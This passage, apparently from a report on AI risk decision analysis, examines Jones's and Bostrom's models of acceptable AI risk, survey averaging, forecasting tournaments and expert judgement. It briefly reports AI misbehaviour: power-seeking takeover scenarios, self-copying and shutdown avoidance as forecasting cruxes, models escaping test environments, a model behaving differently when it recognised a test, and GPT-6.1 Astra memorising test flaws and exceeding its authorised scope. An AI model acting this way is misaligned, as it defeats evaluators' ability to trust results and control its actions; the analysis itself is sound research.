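Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk the planner should accept. In the last two columns, AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

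| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth makes so little difference in the lower rows because wellbeing has a ceiling when the coefficient is above 1. With a coefficient of 2, if a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units, a year with unlimited consumption is worth 7. A person should accept at most a one in seven chance of death, or 14%, for that gain. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide part of the gain without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so with a coefficient of exactly 1 the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.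 Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use coefficients above 1. His objection is reasonable, but it means rejecting an assumption because of the answer it leads to.

The ceiling doesn't limit the benefit of longer lives. Jones assumes that AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. He also discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births. The expected future is worth 1/(1% + 1%), or 50 years of life, at today's mortality and 1/(1% + 0.5%), or about 67 years, at the lower rate. Giving up 50 years for a chance of 67 is worthwhile at any risk below 25%, even if nobody gets richer. This is why the cutoffs for coefficients of 2 and 3 all rise to between 26% and 31% when mortality falls.

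The answer also depends on who is choosing, which a cutoff for an average person doesn't show. With a coefficient of 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, an American with average consumption would never start the AI. Someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 times her own consumption, so she would run the AI for more than five years and accept a total risk of about 10%.

### How long to wait for superintelligence

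Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves growth aside and counts years of life. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With *x* for the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

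(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the cutoff would be 33%.

Both cutoffs depend only on the assumed lifespans, not on evidence about AI risk. Suppose someone doubts that AI could stop ageing, and gives the 1,400-year lifespan a 10% chance and a 60-year lifespan the other 90%. Her average would be 194 years, and her cutoff would still be 79%. It stays high because the calculation values the thousandth extra year as much as the first. Bostrom himself says that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although someone who only maximised life expectancy would be indifferent to it.

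Bostrom's most important assumption is that only people alive today count. He says he has left future generations for later work, which he may never do. Suppose people not yet born would live another *F* years of life for each person alive now, provided humanity survives. The condition becomes

(1 − *x*)(1400 + *F*) > 40 + *F*

If the population stayed at today's size for another 10,000 years, *F* would be 10,000 and the cutoff would be about 12%. For 100,000 years it would be about 1.3%. These figures assume that superintelligence doesn't change the number of future people. If it protected them against other dangers, the cutoff would be higher. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction, when everyone who might ever live counts. His two papers support very different policies mainly because he counts different people in each.

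People who want to stop AI development can accept Bostrom's arithmetic if they put the risk of disaster above 97%. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, regard disaster as almost certain. Someone who thinks a 10% risk is already intolerable has to dispute the model itself, perhaps by counting future generations or by denying that a company may risk the lives of people who never agreed to it. They could also object that the model only compares launching now with never launching, when waiting might be better than both.

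Bostrom's later models include the option of delaying a launch while safety research lowers its risk by a fixed percentage each year and people go on dying of other causes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than the share of people who die in the meantime but would have survived a launch. For example, suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by about 2 percentage points. About 2.5% of people would die in that year, and 80% of them would have survived a launch, so the loss is also about 2 points. Because the gain and the loss are so close, the best wait is only eight months.

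The table shows the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for an initial risk of 50%. Each row adds one assumption to those of the row above.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
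| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years count for less in a longer life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting alone changes the answer from launching immediately to waiting 29 years when safety research is slow, but none of these assumptions changes the answer by as much as a year when research is fast.

Bostrom also considers a pause after developers have a system that could become superintelligent but before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards that point and then being ready to pause briefly. In one scenario, developers would reach that point in five years and the initial risk would be 20%. If they could speed up their work, the best plan would be to launch 3.7 years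 earlier than they otherwise would.

The length of the recommended pause depends largely on how long he assumes each period of progress will last. He assumes very rapid progress for the first 0.3 years, fairly rapid progress for the next year, and moderate or slow progress for the five years after that. Across his eight scenarios and seven levels of initial risk, the best plan includes a pause in 44 cases. In 32 of those cases, the pause ends exactly when one of these periods does, at 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. Nobody knows how long such periods would last, so the model gives little support to a pause of any particular length.

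Giving extra weight to old, sick and poor people shortens the best wait before launching superintelligence, because they have less to lose by an early launch. A medical breakthrough that didn't need superintelligence would lengthen it, because people could wait without dying.

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later pauses, push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. Computing power could also keep growing during a pause, making AI progress dangerously fast once the pause ends. These warnings are plausible, but his calculations don't include them.

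### One survey and several averages

Even when people agree on a model, the answer can depend on how they summarise uncertain inputs. In 2022 the philanthropic Future Fund put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if people invent artificial general intelligence, and offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry by a health economist who writes as Froolow, gives a headline figure of 1.6%.

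Froolow used a chain of six steps from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The chain begins with strong incentives to build such AI and ends with AI taking power from humanity in a way that amounts to an existential catastrophe. In a survey, 42 readers of online forums gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one drew a respondent's answer for each step, separately and at random, and multiplied the six answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to study why nobody has found alien civilisations.

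More than half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. When the probabilities of the steps in a chain are multiplied, one very low probability makes the product low, however high the others are. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change the result.

But the headline figure depends on the kind of average. Froolow used the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies all the odds together, takes the root (the 5,000th root for 5,000 simulations), and converts the result back into a probability. The survey supports at least three different answers:

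| Method | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Ordinary average for each question, then multiply | 9.7% |
| Multiply within each simulation, then take the ordinary average | 9.7% |
| Multiply within each simulation, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The two middle rows match because, when the computer draws each answer independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Including uncertainty therefore does not change the ordinary average. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from applying the geometric mean at a different stage, although Froolow presents it as the effect of including uncertainty.

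Readers of the essay objected that a person choosing under uncertainty should use the ordinary average, and they are right for an expected-value calculation. Suppose the developer in the release example thinks the chance of danger is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 1.6%. If she used the geometric mean, she would choose full release, because 1.6% is below the 3.2% break-even point. But full release would be worth 9.89 if the chance is 0.1% and −12 if it is 20%, an average of about −1. Staged release would be worth about 5.5 on average.

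Froolow conceded that he had no principled reason for preferring the geometric mean here. He thinks people should look at the whole distribution, because someone in a low-risk world needs a different strategy from someone in a high-risk one. This advice is useful if the distribution describes possible worlds, but Froolow's describes survey answers. One respondent might say 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on unpredictable chance events. Another might say 50% because she doesn't know whether the problem is very easy or nearly impossible. The survey records both answers as 50%, although more research could help only the second respondent choose a strategy.

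Mixing answers from different people can also distort the result. Suppose a pessimist gives each of six steps a 90% chance and an optimist gives each 10%. Multiplying the steps gives 53% for the pessimist and one in a million for the optimist, an average of about 27%. If a computer runs the model many times, picking each step's answer at random from either person, the average falls to 1.6%, because few runs take every answer from the pessimist. Froolow acknowledges that the method fails when answers to different steps are related. Murray and colleagues avoided this problem in their cyberattack models by taking all the values in each run from one expert.

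### Allowing for a flawed argument

All these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a correction for this, using the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. When a physicist calculates that the chance of disaster is one in a million, she has found the chance of disaster if her argument is right. With *X* for the disaster and *A* for the argument being sound, the overall probability is

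P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

Suppose an argument implies a risk of one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The total risk is then about 11 in a million, of which ten in a million comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the original estimate from one in a million to one in a billion would only reduce the total to about ten in a million. Checking the argument until the chance of a flaw fell to one in 10,000 would reduce it to about two in a million.

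A calculation with no arithmetic errors can still give the wrong answer if it rests on a false assumption. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to explode with a force of about six million tons of TNT. The force reached 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion.

The developer in the release example would make the same decision at a risk of 11 in a million as at one in a million, since both are far below 3.2%. But the difference matters to a regulator whose limit is one in a million. The difference also matters more for AI than for particle physics, because arguments about AI have a weaker basis. In the safety-case example, a 5% chance of a flaw made the overall risk 500 times the claimed limit.

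The correction can also lower an alarming estimate. If an argument implies a 20% risk but has a one in three chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were flawed, the overall risk is about 14%.

The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument is flawed. If it were also one in a million, the correction would change nothing. Someone who uses 1% needs a reason that doesn't come from the flawed argument, such as the record of similar technologies. That reason could be flawed as well, so correcting the estimate never produces a final figure. A decision-maker can stop when further corrections would no longer change her choice.

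### Changing one input, all the inputs or the structure

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input and holds the others fixed. This is easy to understand and shows that the yearly risk matters in Jones's first model. But the results hold only near the starting values. Elsewhere, changing the same input can have the opposite effect. With infinite consumption and a coefficient of 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves mortality unchanged, because extinction then destroys more of what people value. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%.

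The reversal happens because Jones lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, which nearly cancels the lower mortality rate of 0.5%. With AI, the future is then worth about 2,000 years of life, compared with about 180 without it. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, he finds that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%. An analyst who started with the unchanged mortality rate and varied one input at a time would miss these effects.

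Simulations change all the inputs at once, so they can find such combinations. Analysts can also sort the results to see which inputs matter most. Froolow compared simulations in which the risk was below 3% with those in which it was above 35%. One of the most informative questions was whether an AI that had started to seek power could gain enough to take control from humanity. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts also differed most from the whole group on this question, with an average of 76% compared with 57%. Research on that step might therefore do more to settle the disagreement than research on whether companies will want to build such AI, which almost everyone in the survey expected.

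Froolow's simulations, like Jones's simulations of spending, depend on the range of inputs. In reply to a reader, Froolow dropped the lowest 10% of answers, and his headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Running more simulations also cannot show that the model has the wrong form.

Changing the structure can have a much larger effect. If six independent events each have a 50% chance of happening, the risk of catastrophe is 1.6% when all six are required and 98.4% when any one is enough. Froolow tested his results by using only the experts' answers, by substituting adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, and by merging the six steps into four. The general pattern held each time, but every version was a chain in which all the steps had to happen. He had found no published model with probabilities attached in which any one event was enough. Real risks probably involve several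 routes to catastrophe, each with several steps.

Structural tests could continue indefinitely, because nobody can list every possible model. A practical approach is to ask critics which missing feature would most change the decision, and then add it. For Bostrom's first calculation, that feature is future generations. Adding them takes one extra term and would reveal much more than trying ten more values for life expectancy.

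Averaging the results of two plausible models works when they disagree about facts but can fail when they disagree about values. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a coefficient of 2 and gives logarithmic utility the other 1%. Logarithmic utility assigns infinite value to infinite consumption, which makes her average infinite too, so she should accept almost any risk of extinction for a chance at infinite consumption. This resembles Pascal's mugging, except that the enormous stakes come from a way of measuring wellbeing instead of a stranger's threat. Cluster thinking would prevent this by limiting the weight given to logarithmic utility.

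### When it pays to find out which model is right

The value of information is how much better a person could expect to do by learning something before choosing. Suppose the developer in the release example has two equally credible models, with estimates of 1% and 20% for the chance of danger. Their average is 10.5%.

| Option | Value if the 1% model is right | Value if the 20% model is right | Average |
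|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 8.9 | −12 | −1.55 |
| Staged release | 6.85 | 4 | 5.43 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staged release has the best average. Learning which model is right is worth about 1.0 unit, because she could then choose full release in the first case and raise the average to 6.45. The study that could tell a 1% risk from a 39% one was worth about the same.

Even when models disagree widely, finding out which is right may not be useful. If the models gave 5% and 16%, the average would be the same, but staged release would be best under both, so learning which was right would be worth nothing. A study can also be too unreliable to be useful. Suppose a study of the 1% and 20% models identifies the right one 80% of the time. Even a result pointing to the 1% model would lower the developer's estimate only to 4.8%, which is still above the break-even point, so she would choose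 staged release whatever the result. The study has to be right more than about 89% of the time to be worth anything. At 95%, it is worth about 0.57 units.

Bostrom's models of safety testing show a similar pattern. He assumes that a new system's risk is unknown and could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, and that developers test the system each time safety work cuts its risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's current risk, so the tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Testing improves the expected outcome by between 0.06% and 3.6% across his eight scenarios. In one of them, developers launch two years earlier on average and accept slightly more risk, because good results make further waiting unnecessary. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to having modeled the tests as infrequent and insensitive. He adds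 that tests are useful only if developers are willing to act on the results.

### What would settle the disputes

People can check whether the models lead to different choices before arguing about which one to use. At a one-time risk of 1%, adopting AI is better than never adopting it in both Jones's table and Bostrom's first calculation. At 10%, the two give different answers unless Jones's planner has nearly logarithmic utility or expects AI to lengthen lives. Two people who both believe the risk is about 1% therefore don't need to choose between these models to agree that adopting AI is better than never adopting it, although they may still disagree about waiting.

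Some of the remaining disputes are about facts, and the most useful fact to measure may be how quickly safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's table, if research halves the risk every year, people with different views about discounting and quality of life should all wait between three and four years. If it lowers the risk by only 1% a year, they should wait anywhere from no time to 29 years, depending on those views. As Gan pointed out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Researchers could start with smaller, countable outcomes, such as how often successive models break out of a test environment, although progress on those may not carry over to superintelligence.

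Evidence could also help researchers estimate the coefficient of risk aversion. In Jones's model, someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at about 5.3 times her own annual consumption if the coefficient is 1, but at 2.5 times if it is 2. Researchers can compare these values with what richer and poorer people pay to avoid danger. But they would be extrapolating from today's incomes to a world 55 times richer, and the coefficient may not stay the same over that range.

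Disputes about a model's structure are harder to settle, but different structures can lead to different predictions. If a catastrophe requires a long chain of events, there should usually be many incidents in which the first few steps happen and a later one doesn't. If any one of several failures is enough to cause a catastrophe, there may be much less warning. Modellers could predict how many partial failures will happen in the next year, and of what kind, then compare their predictions with incident reports.

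The choice of whether to count people who don't yet exist can move the acceptable risk from 97% to about 1%, and no experiment can show which choice is right. A company that relies on a calculation like Bostrom's should therefore say whose lives it counted and also give the result of counting differently.

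## How accurate forecasts and expert judgement are

Whichever risk model a developer chooses, people have to supply many of its inputs. The probability of danger, for example, comes from forecasters, specialists or the developer's own staff, so its accuracy depends on how well they forecast. People usually also want to adjust the model's estimate using their judgement, which helps only if such adjustments tend to make estimates more accurate.

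### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 people took part, and the 172 questions covered threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some participants were specialists in those subjects, and the others were superforecasters, who had ranked near the top of earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on geopolitics and economics.

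Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams with others from their own group, and finally in teams that mixed the groups. The Institute could not wait until 2100 to reward correct forecasts, so it also asked participants to predict each other's answers. There is some evidence that people who do this well also forecast near-term events well, but nobody knows whether they forecast distant events well too.

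Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median answers for harm from AI by 2100:

| Event caused by AI | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for every kind of extinction risk, but the gap was much wider for AI than for nuclear war or disease. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. Some readers blamed the format, because participants had dozens of other questions to discuss and some had barely encountered the arguments about AI before.

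### Sceptics and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. It recruited 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two specialists) who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and 11 "concerned" specialists whom it expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe here means extinction, or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years.

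Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this century may matter so much. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. In these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 cruxes.

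The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence was due to the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%).

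The Institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how much specialists in general differ. The participants had plenty of time, which makes lack of time a less likely explanation for the gap, and they could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side probably wasn't the main problem.

They also agreed about more than the headline figures suggest. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the concerned group at 40%, where "very bad" included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. They differed on four points:

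- how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant way
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing every last human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond

On the first point, the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The third point explains only part of the gap, because the groups also disagreed about an outcome that would not require killing everyone. Sceptics gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, and concerned participants gave 32%.

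These differences rested on a disagreement about what counts as evidence. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. One of the best cruxes was therefore whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics in a way that theory had not, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. Even so, the median pair of opponents expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

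A small change in belief can change a decision when a larger one does not. To show how informative the better cruxes were, Rosenberg and colleagues describe two typical cases, both involving an event with a 20% chance of happening. A concerned participant at 25% would move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic at 1% would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. If these were chances of danger in the release example, the concerned participant would choose a staged release either way. The sceptic would switch from full to staged release if the event happened, because 3.37% is just above the break-even point of 3.2%.

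Researchers in other fields report more changes of mind after working with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them said that someone had changed their mind, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. But those collaborations usually produced new experiments, whereas the AI forecasters had only arguments, and no experiment could have settled their dispute in eight weeks.

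### Forecasts that have come due

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on four tests of AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
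| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters made the larger error. Their median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, ten years too late, and the specialists' was 2030.

The same people overestimated progress in green technology. They expected machines to remove at least 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So their errors about AI don't come from a general habit of underestimating technology, and assuming that everything will happen sooner wouldn't correct their forecasts.

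The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others that regularly answers new questions. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

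That result is less dramatic than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had together solved three of the problems, and none had solved more than one. A system that solves 14% of such problems in general would solve five or more out of 15 only about one time in 20, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the optimizer's curse applies here too, since the best score among many models is likely to be a lucky one.

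In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The best system at the start of the survey managed 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The forecasts were for December, so this doesn't prove them wrong, but it does mean that AI made most of the progress expected by the end of the year within three weeks of the survey's start.

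Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. Company leaders' better record on the speed of progress is no reason to trust their judgement of its dangers, which they have an interest in understating.

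Superforecasters have changed their views on AI in response to events. The panel's superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale in nine months, about twice the experts' rise. They also now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years before the experts do. Results may change people's minds faster than debate does, even among those who were slow to change their minds in a debate.

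Even the organisers of a forecasting panel can misread its answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report on its LEAP panel, *Introducing LEAP*, treated panellists' predictions of how other panellists would later judge AI progress as if they were probabilities of that progress. The Institute corrected the report after readers complained.

### From short-term questions to rare, distant ones

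Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions that close within a year or two. In a 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. But forecasts for 2100 look more than 70 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues have checked some political forecasts over 25 years. On certain kinds of question, the experts still beat simple extrapolation, although they were much less accurate than on forecasts of two years or less.

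Large collections of forecasts look trustworthy on average. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied. But the researchers found systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas, which are the ones that matter for decisions about advanced AI.

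A forecaster can also have a good average score while being seriously wrong about rare events. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. If events have a true chance of 5%, a forecaster who gives them 0% should expect a score of 0.0500, and one who gives them 5% should expect 0.0475. These scores are almost the same, but in the release example the first forecaster would choose full release, worth 4.5 units at a 5% risk, and the second would choose a staged release, worth 6.25.

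Individual participants in the tournament similarly did no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and a forecaster who always predicts no change will look skilled until an important change occurs.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether more accurate participants held different views about extinction, and found that the correlations between short-term accuracy and long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, for AI and for other dangers. Superforecasters and specialists also scored about equally across the resolved questions, so a reader can't use their track records to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

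The AI results alone favour the specialists. If the four results in the table were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios would make them about 65 times as probable on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But they all depend on improvements in language models, so they aren't independent, and the true ratio could be closer to the two to four that each result gives alone. These results are also only evidence about how fast AI improves, which is one part of the risk.

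Differing views on whether vastly superhuman AI will arrive might explain little of the disagreement about risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance to vastly superhuman AI by 2100 and a 1.2% chance to catastrophe if it arrives, for an overall risk of 0.12%. If recent progress persuades her to raise the first number to 90%, her overall estimate rises ninefold to 1.1%, still far below the concerned group's 20%. To close the rest of the gap, she would have to change her mind about what such AI would do.

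Waiting for the outcome wouldn't do much to show which group is right either. The sceptics give a 99.88% probability that humanity will reach 2100 without an AI catastrophe, and the concerned group gives 80%. If that happens, the likelihood ratio is only 1.25, so someone who now thinks the two groups equally likely to be right would end up 56% confident in the sceptics. If a catastrophe happens, there may be no survivors to compare the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on these numbers is therefore strong against any claim that forecasters' track records show the numbers to be reliable.

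### Whether judgement improves a formula

Psychologists have compared human judgement with formulas since the 1940s, and judgement has generally done worse. This matters when a developer prefers her own judgement to a risk model's estimate.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as how a patient would respond to treatment or whether a prisoner would reoffend. Both used the same kind of information, such as test scores and personal history, but in clinical prediction a person weighed it in their head, while in statistical prediction a fixed rule combined it. Meehl found 16 to 20 usable comparisons, depending on how strictly he judged them, and in all but one the rule did as well as the person or better.

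*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) examined 136 studies in medicine, psychology and related fields that compared people's predictions with those made by rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, rules were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and people in 6% to 16%, with little difference in the rest. People's experience didn't change the pattern, and they did worse relative to the rules when they also had information from an interview.

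Part of the reason is inconsistency. The same psychologist may judge the same file differently on Monday and on Friday, and a formula won't. Lewis Goldberg tested this in 1970 with 29 psychologists who had judged from personality test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Robyn Dawes set his results beside those of some simpler rules in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979):

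| Method | Average correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The psychologist | 0.28 |
| A formula that imitates the psychologist | 0.31 |
| A formula that gives every score equal weight | 0.34 |
| A formula fitted to known diagnoses | 0.46 |

The second row may be the most surprising. A crude model of a psychologist's judgement did better than the psychologist because it applied the same policy every time.

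These studies are mostly about whether a formula should replace a person, but companies more often let a person adjust the formula's answer. Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where software produced a forecast and planners could then change it. The changes made forecasts more accurate on average at three of the companies and less accurate at the fourth, a retailer.

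Large adjustments improved forecasts more than small ones, which often made them less accurate. A planner who made a big change usually had a reason, such as a promotion that the software didn't know about, while many of the small changes were probably tinkering. Downward adjustments helped much more often than upward ones, which were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues took this as a sign of optimism about sales. A developer who hopes to release a model is similarly tempted to adjust a risk estimate downwards.

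The planners had more to add than Meehl's clinicians did, because their software mostly projected past sales forward and couldn't account for promotions. Judgement is most likely to help when the formula is simple and the person has information that it leaves out. Both conditions apply more to today's AI risk models than to most medical formulas.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case where a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he is 90% likely to go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction and conclude that he won't go. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data.

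People too often think they have found an exception to a formula. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and an expert overrules it 20 times. In five of those cases, she knows a decisive fact and correctly reverses a mistake. In the other 15, she has only a hunch. The formula was right in its usual 80% of these, so she spoils 12 correct answers and fixes three wrong ones. She ends up with 76 right, but would have had 85 if she had intervened only in the five clear cases.

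In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that used a test to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire against the test's recommendation. Managers who made more of these exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner.

A broken leg should therefore be a specific fact that other people can check, and it should clearly outweigh what the formula already includes. AI developers do come across such facts. If testers find that a model recognised a test and behaved differently, its reassuring score means little in any formula. Other examples are OpenAI's discovery that Astra had memorised some of the software flaws in a test, and GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its authorised scope. A developer's feeling that a model is safe after months of working with it is closer to a hunch.

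Given what Fildes and colleagues found about optimism, a company could make it easier to raise a risk estimate than to lower it. For example, any senior reviewer could raise an estimate, but lowering one would require a written reason checked by someone outside the project. These estimates would be too high on average. That is acceptable when a false alarm leads to an unnecessary staged release, which is a loss of 3 units in the example, but much less reasonable when it leads to years of delay.

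### Scoring the parts before the whole

Another way to use judgement is to control when people form it. In 1955 the Israeli army asked Daniel Kahneman, then a 21-year-old psychologist, to improve the interviews it used to assign recruits. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, which predicted very little. Kahneman gave them six traits, such as sociability and sense of responsibility, and told them to ask factual questions about each and score it before going on to the next. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score.

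Kahneman recalled in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the old interviews had. To his surprise, the final intuitive score did about as well as the sum, so intuition had become useful once it followed a disciplined look at the details.

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony turned this into a procedure for companies:

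1. Before looking at the evidence, choose a handful of separate factors that should decide the matter.
2. Have people assess each factor on its own evidence, ideally without seeing the other assessments.
3. Compare each with similar past cases instead of rating it in the abstract.
4. Discuss the overall decision only when every factor has a score.

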